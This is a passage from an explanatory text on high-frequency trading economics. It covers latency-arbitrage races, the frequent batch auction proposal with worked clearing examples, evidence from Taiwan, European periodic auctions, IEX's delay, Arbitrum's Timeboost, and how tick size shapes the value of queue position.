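Ibikunle and colleagues counted latency-arbitrage opportunities in 120 US stocks from 2010 to 2023, recording one whenever the midpoint moved more than a cent past the previous best quote. They found an average of 68 per stock per day. London's figure of 537 is much higher but not directly comparable, because a US opportunity had to be worth more than a tick, while the average London race was worth half a tick. When there were more opportunities, fast firms did slightly more taking and slightly less making, which is consistent with the London finding that races are bad for makers.

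*Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) uses reasoning similar to the information horizon to study US stocks from December 2023 to December 2025. A fast firm needed about 29 microseconds to see a change in the order book and get a new order back to the exchange. Roughly 25 percent of order-book events came sooner than that after the previous event, so they could not have been reactions to it. Some were responses to a shared signal, and others were unrelated orders. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of events in races, but it makes it unlikely that races have disappeared.

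The same bunching occurs in futures. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied over a year of data on the Nasdaq-100 future traded at CME, the Chicago exchange group, and found that the exchange often processed consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond of each other. He reports a pattern after trades that resembles a race but leaves open why the orders arrive so close together.

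Cryptocurrency exchanges are a partial exception. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examines arbitrage that traders carry out in two quick steps. On Binance, in sequences that began with a maker order, the most common gap between the steps, measured by volume, was initially 70 to 80 milliseconds. In the last few months of the data, the gap was less than 10 milliseconds for almost all the volume. Profit per sequence fell over time, whereas profit per unit in ES-SPY arbitrage barely changed as traders got faster. The paper suggests that competition between arbitrageurs increased.

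### Whether half a tick matters

The most common objection is that the sums, such as a tax of 53 pence on a £10,000 trade, are trivial. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, said that "widespread latency arbitrage is a myth." Aquilina and colleagues concede part of the objection, writing that ordinary households need not worry about the tax when they make decisions about retirement and savings.

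They reply that small amounts add up over very large volumes. A 17 percent cut in the cost of liquidity would matter to large investors, and $5 billion a year is a large sum even without futures, government bonds, currencies and options. Much of it goes to a few trading firms and their suppliers, which gives them a strong reason to defend the present system.

The reply seems right about large investors. A fund that traded £10 billion of shares a year outside races would pay about £530,000 toward the tax. The objection is also wrong to focus on the cost per trade, because a small cost on each of millions of trades can still be worth removing if removing it costs little. In the model, firms spend as much on the race as they win from it, but the London records contain only their gains, so the claim that the race wastes most of the money still depends on the model.

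## The proposal to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim concluded from the ES-SPY races that exchanges should stop matching orders one at a time. They proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a second or a tenth of a second, and clears them together at one price. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions: Slowing Down Markets to the Blink of an Eye* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2014) describes the mechanics.

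### The rules of the auction

The exchange divides the trading day into equal intervals. During each one, traders send ordinary limit orders, which specify a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, and can change or cancel them freely. Nobody else sees the orders until the interval ends. The exchange then works out how many shares buyers want and sellers offer at each price, and finds the price at which the two amounts balance. All trades take place at this price, and orders from buyers who bid more or sellers who asked for less are filled completely.

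Often the buy and sell amounts do not balance exactly, and the exchange has to ration the orders whose limit equals the clearing price. It fills orders left over from earlier intervals first, then divides what remains among orders from the latest interval in proportion to their size. *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish 2023) describes this as price-time priority with time in discrete units. An order that has stood for several intervals keeps its place ahead of newcomers, but arriving a microsecond before another order in the same interval gives no advantage.

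An order that does not trade stays for the next auction unless its owner cancels it. If the highest bid is below the lowest offer, nothing trades, which would probably be the usual outcome in most stocks at such short intervals. After each auction, the exchange publishes the price, the quantity traded and the orders still waiting. This is the same information a continuous market publishes, but it comes once per interval.

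### A batch with six orders

Suppose an interval ends with these orders for the invented stock. Q's order is left over from the previous interval, and the others are new.

| Trader | Side | Shares | Limit price |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Buy | 300 | $10.03 |
| Q (carried over) | Buy | 100 | $10.01 |
| R | Buy | 300 | $10.01 |
| V | Buy | 100 | $10.01 |
| T | Sell | 600 | $10.00 |
| U | Sell | 400 | $10.02 |

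The exchange adds up the orders that would accept each price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 800 | 600 |
| $10.01 | 800 | 600 |
| $10.02 | 300 | 1,000 |
| $10.03 | 300 | 1,000 |

At $10.00, buyers want 200 shares more than T offers, and all of them would pay more, so the price has to be higher. At any price above $10.01, Q, R and V drop out and only P's 300 shares are left. The clearing price is therefore $10.01.

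P bid more than $10.01, so it buys all 300 shares and pays two cents less than its limit. T sells all 600 shares and receives a cent more than it asked for. The three buyers at $10.01 want 500 shares, but only 300 are left. Q comes first and gets its 100. R and V split the other 200 three to one, so R buys 150 and V buys 50. The rest of R's and V's orders and U's offer carry over to the next interval, where they rank ahead of new orders at the same prices.

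Sometimes a range of prices balances the two sides. If P and T had been the only traders and T had offered exactly 300 shares, any price from $10.00 to $10.03 would have worked, and the exchange would have used the midpoint.

### Why a small head start stops paying

Sniping depends on news reaching some traders in time to act and others too late. In a continuous market, every piece of public news creates such a gap, however small, but in a batch auction the gap matters only if the news arrives very close to the end of the interval.

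Suppose a slow firm needs 8 milliseconds to learn of a price jump in Chicago and get an order to New York, and a fast firm needs 6.5 (roughly the one-way times on the old cables and on Spread Networks' line). The New York exchange runs an auction every 100 milliseconds. Both firms can respond before the auction if the jump comes in the first 92 milliseconds of the interval, and neither can if it comes in the last 6.5. The fast firm has an advantage only if the jump comes in the 1.5 milliseconds between, which is 1.5 percent of the interval. In general, if δ is the difference between the firms' times and τ is the length of the interval, speed matters for a share δ/τ of news.

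With about a thousand ES-SPY opportunities a day, a firm with a 1.5-millisecond speed advantage could use it about 15 times a day if the batch interval were 100 milliseconds, and once or twice if it were one second. In London, the winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. With a 100-millisecond interval, a 10-microsecond lead would matter in one opportunity out of 10,000, or about once every ten trading days at a thousand opportunities a day.

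The share falls to zero if the news is the price from another auction held at the same moment. If the Chicago future also traded in batches on the same schedule, each new price would come out at the start of an interval, and both firms would have plenty of time to respond.

A maker also benefits from the extra time. In the continuous model, a maker as fast as its rivals usually loses the race because they outnumber it. In the auction, its cancellation counts if it arrives before the interval ends, no matter how many rivals have sent orders first.

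### Why firms with the same news have to outbid each other

News can still arrive too near the end of an interval for a slow maker to withdraw its quote. Suppose the maker is offering 100 shares at $10.01, the value jumps to $10.05 and five fast firms see it in time. In a continuous market, the first firm to reach the quote would gain $4. In the auction, all five compete on price, and a firm that bids $10.03 gets nothing if another bids $10.04. The firms bid up to about $10.05, which becomes the clearing price. The slow maker sells at the new value and loses nothing.

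This works only if at least two firms have seen the news, because a single fast firm could bid $10.01 and take the whole gain. In practice there usually seems to be competition, since an average race in the London records included about three attempts to trade. The firms' signals in those records were also often wrong, so real bidders would hold different estimates of the value and some would bid cautiously. The maker would then probably recover most of its loss, but perhaps not all.

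In the basic model, where public news is the only risk to a market maker, eliminating sniping also eliminates the spread. In real markets, private information would keep the spread above zero. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating sniping in London would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 percent.

### How long the interval has to be

Imagine that every firm is slow and the makers quote a spread close to zero. One firm now considers paying for speed. It would be the only fast bidder, so it would keep the full jump *J* on each of the *Q* units that the makers offer, but only when a jump falls in the small part of the interval where speed matters. Nobody pays for speed if

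(δ/τ) · λ_jump · E(*J*) · *Q* < *c*

where λ_jump is again the rate of jumps and *c* the cost of speed per unit of time.

In the earlier example, the jump was 5 cents and staying in the race cost each firm 0.91 cents per jump. The batch interval therefore has to be at least 5.5 times as long as the speed advantage with one unit on offer, and at least 55 times as long with ten. For ten units, that is about 80 milliseconds for the 1.5-millisecond advantage and about 5 milliseconds for a 100-microsecond advantage. The number of units matters because makers who no longer fear sniping will offer more shares, which increases the prize for a lone sniper.

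The proposed interval of 100 milliseconds is therefore a reasonable but rough figure. The calculation also leaves out the second firm, which would gain very little by buying the same equipment because the two firms would then bid against each other. A shorter interval might be enough where several firms are already fast. Budish lists the best length as an open research question.

### Waiting for the auction

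An order that arrives at a random moment waits half the auction interval on average, or 50 milliseconds if the interval is 100 milliseconds. In Aldridge's model, traders differ in how much they dislike waiting. Her simulation of a continuous exchange produced 52 percent more total benefit for traders than a batch auction, partly because even the most urgent traders had to wait for the auction. This result depends on how much waiting harms traders. A person buying shares for retirement takes far longer than 50 milliseconds to press the button, and large funds spread their orders over hours, so the wait seems unlikely to do either any real harm.

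The cost of waiting is more plausible for professional traders. A market maker that has just bought in one market often wants to sell a related product immediately, and it risks a price move while it waits for the next auction. It would pass some of this cost on through wider spreads. For a 50-millisecond wait, the cost is probably small compared with the saving from not being sniped, but the basic model cannot test this because its market makers bear no cost for holding the security.

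### Bidding at the last moment

Another common worry is that traders would wait until the end of the interval to submit orders, as bidders do in online auctions with a fixed closing time. Those bidders wait partly to hide their interest from rivals. In a batch auction the orders are sealed, so traders can't see each other's bids and reveal nothing by bidding early. Waiting still lets a trader use the latest outside news, and firms would probably send or revise many orders in the last few milliseconds. But being able to wait slightly longer than a rival is the same speed advantage as before, and it matters for only a fraction δ/τ of the news. Firms would still have some reason to compete on speed, but the gain may be too small to pay for a new cable.

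Batch auctions would also make bursts of messages easier to handle. Budish notes that continuous exchanges sometimes develop backlogs, as they did during the stock market's flash crash of May 6, 2010, and a sudden swing in US Treasury prices on October 15, 2014. Trading firms also have to choose between checking their programs' orders for errors and sending them sooner. A fixed interval between auctions would give the exchange time to compute the result and firms time for the checks.

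### Exchanges on different clocks

The design is simplest for a stock that trades on one exchange, but a US stock trades on more than a dozen. If one exchange runs auctions while the rest trade continuously, the best bid elsewhere may change several times during an auction interval. The auction could then produce a price that Rule 611 of Regulation NMS prohibits because another exchange displays a better one. The 2014 paper by Budish and colleagues includes a modified auction to fit the regulation, so the economists did not consider the rule a fatal obstacle.

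If two exchanges run auctions at different moments, prices from one reach the other in the middle of its interval. These prices are like any other public news to the second exchange. Everyone sees them in time unless they arrive near the end of the interval, so the speed race does not return. However, a trader who wants to buy on one exchange and sell on the other must make the two trades at different times, and the price may move in between.

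Even with synchronized auctions, the prices of ES and SPY can separate because each product clears by itself. Batching removes the profit from being first to notice the gap but does not keep the prices together. Budish and four co-authors have since proposed an extension called flow trading, in which a trader can submit a single order for a portfolio, such as "buy SPY and sell ES," and the market prices the two products together. This is a much larger change than batching a single order book.

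### Prices that come less often

Aldridge mainly objects that no price can form between auctions, so news reaches prices late. This delay is real. In 2011, the gaps between ES and SPY prices lasted about 7 seconds a day in total. If a thousand price jumps a day each waited an average of 50 milliseconds for the next auction, the delays would total 50 seconds. With a one-second interval, they would total more than eight minutes. By this measure, batching makes prices less timely than the race does.

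However, nobody trades at the outdated price during those 50 seconds, because no trades happen between auctions. In a continuous market, the sniper buys at the outdated price. The delay harms only people who use the published price for another purpose, such as setting a price in another market.

Aldridge also cites Du and Zhu, who calculated in 2017 how often a market should hold auctions. If news comes on a schedule, auctions should be as frequent as the news. If it comes unpredictably, they should be much more frequent than the news. This result counts against long intervals but is compatible with the short ones Budish and his co-authors had in mind. At ten auctions a second, a US trading day has 234,000 auctions, or more than 200 for each of the thousand ES-SPY jumps. With one-second intervals, there would be about 23 per jump.

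Private information also complicates the case for batching. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) models a maker that faces both privately informed investors and snipers. It confirms that batch auctions are better than continuous trading when nobody has private information. When some investors do, the comparison depends on more than sniping. For example, a maker in a continuous market can raise its offer after one informed buyer trades, whereas in an auction several informed orders may arrive before the maker learns anything. The estimate of a 17 percent saving assumes that batching removes the losses to public news and leaves other losses unchanged.

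### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

None of these objections seems strong enough to explain why the large stock exchanges have kept continuous trading. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) offer an explanation based on how exchanges earn money.

US exchanges earn little from trading itself. In 2015 the average fee during regular hours, after rebates, was about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. Any exchange can trade any listed stock, and Regulation NMS makes it easy to find and reach the best price, so an exchange that charged noticeably more would lose the business. Online marketplaces for event tickets or vacation rentals, where switching is harder, commonly charge 10 to 30 percent.

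Exchanges rent out space next to their own computers, a service called colocation, and sell data feeds faster than the public one. Only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's computers, so a firm that wants to snipe quotes on Nasdaq cannot use a place beside NYSE's instead. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million from selling speed in 2015, several times as much as from trading fees. Assuming growth of 10 percent a year, they estimate $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

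Their model compares what exchanges earn under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Trading fees | Income from selling speed |
|---|---|---|
| All exchanges trade continuously | Competed down to about zero | Positive |
| One exchange runs batch auctions | That exchange can charge a positive fee | None for that exchange |
| Several exchanges run batch auctions | Competed down to about zero | None |

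A new kind of market often fails because nobody wants to be the first to use it. Budish and colleagues find that a batch exchange would avoid this problem, because makers there are safe from sniping and can offer better prices, and investors go wherever the price is best. The exchange can charge a fee of up to roughly what its customers save. But when rivals copy the design, fees go back to zero and nobody buys speed any more, so all the exchanges earn less than they did at the start.

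As a rough illustration, suppose an exchange earns 1 unit a year from selling speed and would earn 2 a year as the only batch exchange. If its rivals copy it after a year and its profit falls to zero, it is 1 unit ahead after the first year, even after the second, and further behind every year after that. An exchange that expects quick imitation therefore does better to keep continuous trading, as do its rivals. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but this time the exchanges have cooperated. In the model, cooperation is one possible equilibrium when they face the same choice repeatedly, and it requires no explicit agreement.

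A new exchange has no income from speed to protect, but it has to pay its start-up costs and can expect others to copy its design. Budish and colleagues therefore think a regulator could help without requiring every exchange to switch. It could bar others from copying the first batch exchange for a limited period, or reduce the cost and risk of entry. They estimate that the help could be small compared with the sums at stake. In a 2014 speech, Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said she was "wary of prescriptive regulation that attempts to identify an optimal trading speed," but she welcomed solutions that trading venues might adopt by themselves and gave frequent batch auctions as an example. If the theory is right, exchanges have little reason to adopt them without a regulator's help.

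The theory fits the low fees, the growing income from speed and the lack of change at the largest exchanges. But it assumes that batching is better for customers, and exchanges would also have kept continuous trading if customers did not want batching. The fee and revenue figures show that exchanges have a motive to keep continuous trading, but not that this motive is why they have not switched. The prediction that a lone batch exchange would succeed also depends on rules that send orders to the best price. If the SEC repeals Rule 611, brokers could more easily ignore a small exchange with better quotes, and the prediction would become less certain.

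The income from speed also makes it harder to call latency arbitrage unintended. Exchanges write their trading rules, subject to the SEC's approval, and they now earn more than a billion dollars a year from firms that want to win latency races. The exchanges failed to foresee the strategy in the 1990s, but they now know about it and have a financial reason to keep it.

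## Markets that tried batching, delays or selling time priority

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange ran batch auctions every five seconds, much like those Budish and colleagues had proposed. It then switched to continuous trading. No large exchange has switched from continuous trading to batch auctions, so the best available evidence of how batching affects a whole stock market comes from what changed when Taiwan stopped using it. Venues in Europe and the United States have tried smaller changes, and one blockchain network sells a head start.

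### Taiwan gives up its auctions

Taiwan's exchange, about the fifteenth largest in the world, held auctions that differed from the proposal mainly in having longer intervals. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) studied four cuts to the interval between 2010 and 2014, which took it from 25 seconds to 5, and found that they improved the market overall. Tseng, at Yuan Ze University, found that as the interval shortened, institutional investors priced their orders more aggressively and split large orders into more pieces, especially once it reached five seconds.

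Continuous trading began in Taiwan on March 23, 2020, in the middle of the pandemic sell-off. The main index fell 3.7 percent that day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. Comparing trading before and after the change would mix the effects of the new rules and the pandemic. To separate them, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, paired each of the 100 largest Taiwanese stocks with a Korean stock of similar size, trading volume and volatility. They then subtracted the change in the Korean stocks from the change in the Taiwanese ones, a method called difference-in-differences. They mainly compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, which leaves out the worst of the crash. Adding the omitted months back did not change the main results.

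An auction has no quoted spread, so the researchers treated the best unfilled buy and sell orders as the quotes. They then split the taker's cost, called the effective spread, into two parts. If a taker buys at $10.01 when the midpoint is $10.00, the effective spread is twice the difference, or two cents. If the midpoint is $10.004 fifteen seconds later, twice that increase, or 0.8 cents, is adverse selection. The other 1.2 cents, called the realized spread, covers the maker's other costs and its profit.

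| Measure | Change after the switch, relative to Korea |
|---|---|
| Adverse selection | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread | +13.3% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Volatility | +5.4% |

Adverse selection rose by more than a third, as the theory of batch auctions predicts. The theory does not cover the fall in the realized spread, and Indriawan and colleagues could not determine its cause. The realized spread may have fallen because makers who can trade at any moment get rid of unwanted shares sooner than those who have to wait for the next auction, or because new makers added competition. The fall partly offset the rise in adverse selection, and takers ended up paying about 5 percent more.

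This is much less than the 17 percent that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for London. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the London estimate assumes that races disappear and the makers' other costs stay the same. Taiwan also taxes share sales at 0.3 percent, or 0.15 percent for market makers. In London, makers lost about 0.02 percent on trades in races, so a sniper who gained that much in Taiwan would owe far more in tax than it earned. The tax probably prevented many races, and the same switch in a country without it might have raised costs more.

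Only one of the four measures of price accuracy in the main analysis improved, and the other three did not change significantly, although defenders of continuous trading would expect more accurate prices in return. Indriawan and colleagues attribute the extra volume to sniping, but their data do not identify who traded. If they are right, the switch helped the exchange, which earns fees on volume, at the expense of its customers.

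The effect also depended on how heavily a stock traded. Adverse selection rose by 39 percent in the busiest third of the sample and 33 percent in the quietest third, where the fall in the realized spread offset it completely. According to Aldridge's summary, a 2026 study of the same switch by Lee, Riccò and Wang found that continuous trading improved liquidity and price accuracy in the shares of small and medium-sized companies. Faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks.

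The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Indriawan and colleagues examined only the 100 largest companies. Even among these, the harm shrank as trading became less frequent, and the effect may have been beneficial in smaller companies. A stock that rarely trades has few races to prevent, and a market maker may be stuck with unwanted shares for a long time.

Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compares Taiwan with Hong Kong and finds almost nothing but benefits from Taiwan's switch to continuous trading. The firm is one of the world's largest market makers and had a commercial interest in the result. In the year after the switch, the value traded per day rose 95 percent in Taiwan and 80 percent in Hong Kong. The firm calls this an additional 15 percent, but 1.95 divided by 1.80 is 1.08, so the additional growth was about 8 percent.

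Its evidence on spreads is weaker still. The firm used two-minute price volatility as a proxy for the spread and found that it fell from 1.47 to 1.39 basis points. Indriawan and colleagues found that quoted spreads averaged 23 basis points before the switch, about 16 times as much, so the proxy probably reflected something else. The claimed savings of at least 550 million Taiwan dollars a year depend on this proxy. The evidence on depth is better. The number of shares on offer at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, with no such change in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly fewer shares at the best price, so the added depth may lie further from the midpoint.

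Taiwan's experience supports the central claim that batching reduces adverse selection, but it is less informative about auctions every tenth of a second. With auctions that frequent, a market maker would wait one-fiftieth as long to resell unwanted shares, and the interval should still remove most of the value of a head start of a millisecond or less. Shortening the interval would probably reduce the drawbacks of batching more than the benefits, though nobody has tested this on a whole stock market.

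### European auctions that borrow their prices

In 2018 the European Union capped the share of each stock's trading allowed in dark pools, where orders are hidden until they trade. Trading then grew in periodic auction books, which several venues, including Cboe Europe, run alongside continuous trading. These are batch auctions that often last less than a second, and their price must be within the current best bid and offer.

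The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed these auctions and published its findings in 2019. According to Aldridge's account of the findings, 99.9 percent of orders were pegged, meaning that their prices were tied to a reference price from another market. About 80 percent traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. ESMA proposed that systems that trade only at the midpoint should no longer count as helping to form prices.

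Many traders seem to have used the auctions as a replacement for dark pools, since they could still trade at the midpoint there without showing their orders. If so, this was an unintended strategy in the sense used here, because the caps were supposed to move trading to markets with public prices. It required little speed and no learning program.

Borrowing the price from the continuous market also weakens the auction's protection against sniping. In the earlier example, five firms that knew a share was worth $10.05 bid against each other until the slow maker received about the full value. If the continuous market still shows $9.99 and $10.01, a periodic auction cannot clear above $10.01, however high the firms bid. The slow maker avoids the loss only if the continuous quotes move first or if it has time to cancel.

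Periodic auctions seem to reduce adverse selection, according to the preprint *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints*. The preprint also finds that these auctions made up for part of the liquidity lost to the European trading restrictions, but that liquidity and price accuracy both fell overall. Zhang and Ibikunle found in 2023 that sub-second auctions reduced adverse selection but widened spreads and made prices less accurate, according to *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024).

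The wider spreads may come from sorting. If investors without special information move to the auctions, informed takers make up a larger fraction of those who remain in the continuous book. In the formula *h* = *mJ*, *m* rises, so the makers there must quote wider spreads. This effect would come from running the two systems side by side, and an exchange that switched entirely to batching would avoid it. An analysis of the German electricity market, cited in the same 2024 paper, gives this explanation some support. It estimates that replacing continuous trading there with frequent auctions would reduce volume but also lower trading costs and make prices less noisy.

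ESMA reported in April 2026 that continuous trading on public order books declined between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions, periodic auctions and trading with dealers increased (Aldridge, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies*, 2026). The London Stock Exchange's Turquoise platform runs a variant of the periodic auction that matches orders at the midpoint at random moments every few seconds, so that traders cannot time their orders to the end of the interval.

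### Auctions in the United States

In March 2021 Cboe announced that the SEC had approved periodic auctions for BYX, one of its smaller US stock exchanges, alongside its continuous book. Indriawan and colleagues warned that results from BYX would be hard to interpret, because some kinds of traders might move to the auctions while others stayed in the continuous book, as may have happened in Europe. Inverso and colleagues mention OneChronos, a private trading system whose auctions use more complex computation than an ordinary matching engine.

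In December 2022 the SEC proposed an Order Competition Rule, which would have sent many small investors' orders to very short auctions before a dealer could fill them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. Each auction would have handled a single customer's order, unlike the batch auctions Budish and his co-authors proposed, but the rule would have made sub-second auctions routine in US trading. The proposed repeal of Rule 611 would make auctions easier to run alongside continuous exchanges, but also easier for brokers to ignore.

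### What IEX's delay protects

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays every incoming order and cancellation by 350 microseconds. The delay mainly protects pegged orders, whose prices IEX adjusts automatically when the best prices on the national market change. IEX itself receives those prices without the delay.

Suppose the best bid and offer are $9.99 and $10.01, and then both jump by four cents. A sniper's order reaches the entrance to IEX 100 microseconds after the jump, and IEX needs 250 microseconds to learn of the new prices and act on them. (These timings are invented.) The table shows what happens to two different waiting orders.

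| Microseconds after the jump | Hidden sell order pegged to the midpoint, $10.00 | Ordinary offer displayed at $10.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | The sniper's order to buy reaches the entrance | The sniper's order to buy reaches the entrance |
| 120 | No message from the owner | The owner's cancellation reaches the entrance |
| 250 | IEX moves the order to $10.04 | IEX leaves the order at $10.01 |
| 450 | The sniper's order reaches the book and cannot buy at $10.00 | The sniper's order reaches the book and buys at $10.01 |
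| 470 | No message from the owner | The cancellation reaches the book too late |

Without the delay, the sniper would have reached the pegged order at 100 microseconds and bought at $10.00. The delay gives IEX time to adjust the price, so the sniper would need to be more than 200 microseconds earlier to succeed. The delay doesn't protect the displayed offer, because its owner's cancellation and the sniper's order wait equally long, and the sniper still wins by 20 microseconds.

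In a batch auction, the cancellation would almost certainly have arrived in time. Delaying only takers would also protect displayed quotes. But then a taker could see a good price, send an order, and find that the maker had withdrawn the quote during the delay.

The delay does not stop a trader who can predict a price change before it happens. For example, the last shares at a price often disappear from one exchange after another, and a firm that recognizes the pattern early enough can reach a pegged order before IEX moves it. IEX responded with a formula that predicts such changes. In 2020 the SEC approved D-Limit, a displayed order that IEX reprices automatically when the formula predicts a price change. Makers who use D-Limit no longer have to cancel outdated quotes themselves before other traders reach them, but they depend on the accuracy of the exchange's prediction.

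Measuring how much IEX saves investors is harder than measuring the change in Taiwan, because traders choose whether to use IEX. Lower adverse selection there could come from the delay or from the kind of orders it receives. IEX also provides little evidence about batch auctions, since it still processes orders one at a time. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Budish urged the SEC to consider frequent batch auctions in a 2016 letter, when IEX was applying to become an exchange.

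### Arbitrum sells a head start

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions cheaply and then records them on the Ethereum blockchain. A computer called the sequencer orders the transactions, and until April 2025 it did so by arrival time. Traders on Arbitrum race for arbitrage profits too, but their messages travel over public networks with random delays, so slightly faster equipment helps little. Instead, they send many copies of the same transaction and hope that one arrives first. The other copies fail but still cost a fee and appear in the public record, so researchers can count the wasted effort, which they cannot do on a stock exchange.

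Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, model the race as a kind of lottery. *N* traders compete for an opportunity worth *V*, and each copy costs *C*. If a trader sends *k* of the *K* copies, it wins with probability *k*/*K*. Each trader adds copies until one more would raise its expected winnings by no more than *C*, and in equilibrium each one sends

*k* = (*N* − 1)*V* / (*N*²*C*)

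Suppose five traders compete for $10 and each copy costs 10 cents. Each trader sends 16 copies, so together they spend $8 to win $10, and each expects to keep 40 cents. With more traders, even less of the prize would be left.

On April 17, 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start one minute at a time. Traders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, the sequencer delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.

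Suppose that each copy's delay follows an exponential distribution, as in the model, with an average of 100 milliseconds. A single copy from the auction winner takes longer than 200 milliseconds with probability e⁻², or about 14 percent. With two copies, the chance that both take longer than that is e⁻⁴, under 2 percent. If at least one of the winner's copies arrives within 200 milliseconds, nobody else can be first, so the other traders have little reason to send many copies. The auction winner sends more copies than any of them, but the total number of copies falls.

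Capponi and Zhu tested this prediction with daily data for the two months before and after the launch, comparing Arbitrum with Optimism, Polygon, Base and Avalanche, four similar networks that did not change how they ordered transactions. When a sender submitted identical transactions within two seconds, they counted every copy after the first as redundant. Relative to the other networks, Arbitrum's redundant transactions fell by about 0.70 standard deviations, and its revenue from auction payments and failed copies rose by 0.71 to 0.73 standard deviations. The auctions therefore brought in more than the platform lost in fees.

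A second analysis, of Arbitrum alone, gives estimates that are easier to interpret. They imply that redundant transactions fell by 36 to 44 percent and that this revenue rose by 81 to 136 percent, depending on which other influences the calculation includes. The smaller estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level. Because only one network changed its rules, something else that happened to Arbitrum that spring could explain part of the difference. But both sets of results are consistent with the model.

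Traders have also adapted to Timeboost. After its launch, transactions without the head start failed more often. A 2025 study by Messias and Ferreira Torres, cited by Capponi and Zhu, found that use of the fast lane was concentrated and that many transactions failed. Winners can also resell access by passing on other traders' transactions for a payment. The rules allow this, so it may not count as unintended, but it could let a dominant buyer of the head start charge other traders for fast access. Capponi and Zhu calculate that giving the same head start to several winners would reduce the waste further when many traders compete.

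Timeboost reduces the waste from the race but doesn't protect traders whose posted prices are out of date. The auction winner has 200 extra milliseconds to trade against a stale price, and the trader who posted it still loses. Batch auctions are meant to prevent that loss. In the model of Budish and colleagues, if a stock exchange copied Timeboost, the spread would stay about the same and the exchange would keep more of the snipers' profits. That could make Timeboost attractive to exchanges, which would lose their income from selling speed under batch auctions, but investors would have less reason to want it.

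## The one-cent tick and the value of being first in the queue

Arbitrum sells the first place in line, while a stock exchange gives it to whoever posted earliest at the best price. The value of being first on an exchange depends heavily on the tick size.

### When makers would accept less than a cent

Suppose the market makers in a stock would break even with a spread of 0.4 cents, bidding $10.003 and offering at $10.007. Because the tick is one cent, they have to quote $10.00 and $10.01. They buy half a cent below the midpoint, although 0.2 cents would cover their costs. A rival would normally win the business by bidding slightly more, but the next price up is $10.01, and a bid there would trade against the offer immediately. So the makers all quote the same two prices, and the exchange fills their orders by time of arrival.

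Taxis at an airport behave in much the same way. If the city sets the fare above the lowest fare drivers would accept, no driver can attract passengers by charging less, so taxis line up.

One cent is 0.1 percent of a $10 share but only 0.002 percent of a $500 share. This percentage, called the relative tick size, matters most for cheap stocks that trade heavily. According to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, the SEC estimated in 2024 that almost 1,800 stocks would qualify for a half-cent tick because their average spreads were 1.5 cents or less. They made up 66 percent of US share volume but 43 percent of dollar volume, so their average price was about two-fifths that of other stocks.

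A much smaller tick would create a different problem. With no minimum, a trader could get ahead of a waiting $10.00 bid for 10,000 shares by bidding $10.0001, which would cost at most a dollar more. SEC commissioner Uyeda (2024), in *Statement on Adoption of Rule Regarding Regulation NMS*, recalled that the SEC wanted a minimum tick partly to stop traders from gaining priority with insignificant price improvements. Rule 612 of Regulation NMS therefore bars exchanges, brokers and dark pools from displaying, ranking or accepting orders in fractions of a cent for stocks that cost $1 or more. The SEC meant to reward traders for posting early, but it probably did not mean to reward them for posting a microsecond before someone else.

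### What each place in line is worth

An order at the front of the line is more likely to trade than one at the back, and less likely to trade just before the price falls. Suppose the bid is $10.00, the offer is $10.01, and each maker in line at the bid wants 100 shares. One of three things happens next:

- With probability 80 percent, someone sells 100 shares. The first maker buys them and earns half a cent a share relative to the midpoint. Everyone else moves up one place.
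- With probability 10 percent, a large seller trades with the entire line, and the midpoint then falls by one cent to $9.995. Every maker in line loses half a cent a share.
- With probability 10 percent, the midpoint rises by one cent before anyone sells. The makers cancel and start again at the new price.

After a small sale, the same three possibilities apply to the makers still in the queue. The table gives each order's chances until it trades or its owner cancels it.

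| Place in line | Chance of buying from a small seller | Chance of buying from the large seller | Share of purchases just before a fall | Average value per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 11% | 0.35 cents |
| 2 | 64% | 18% | 22% | 0.23 cents |
| 3 | 51% | 24% | 32% | 0.13 cents |
| 4 | 41% | 30% | 42% | 0.06 cents |
| 5 | 33% | 34% | 51% | just under 0 |

The first place in the queue is worth more than a third of the spread. The fifth has a slightly negative value, so the queue stops at four orders. Competition among market makers removes the profit only at the back of the queue, so orders at the front remain profitable.

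If *p* is the chance of a small sale, *d* the chance of a large one, *h* half the spread and *J* the fall in price, the value of place *n* is

V(*n*) = *p* · V(*n* − 1) − *d* · (*J* − *h*)

with V(0) equal to *h*, the profit on a share bought from a small seller. The second maker can only lose from the next event, because a small seller would trade with the first. That risk costs it an average of 0.05 cents. But it also has an 80 percent chance of moving up to a place worth 0.35 cents, which adds 0.28.

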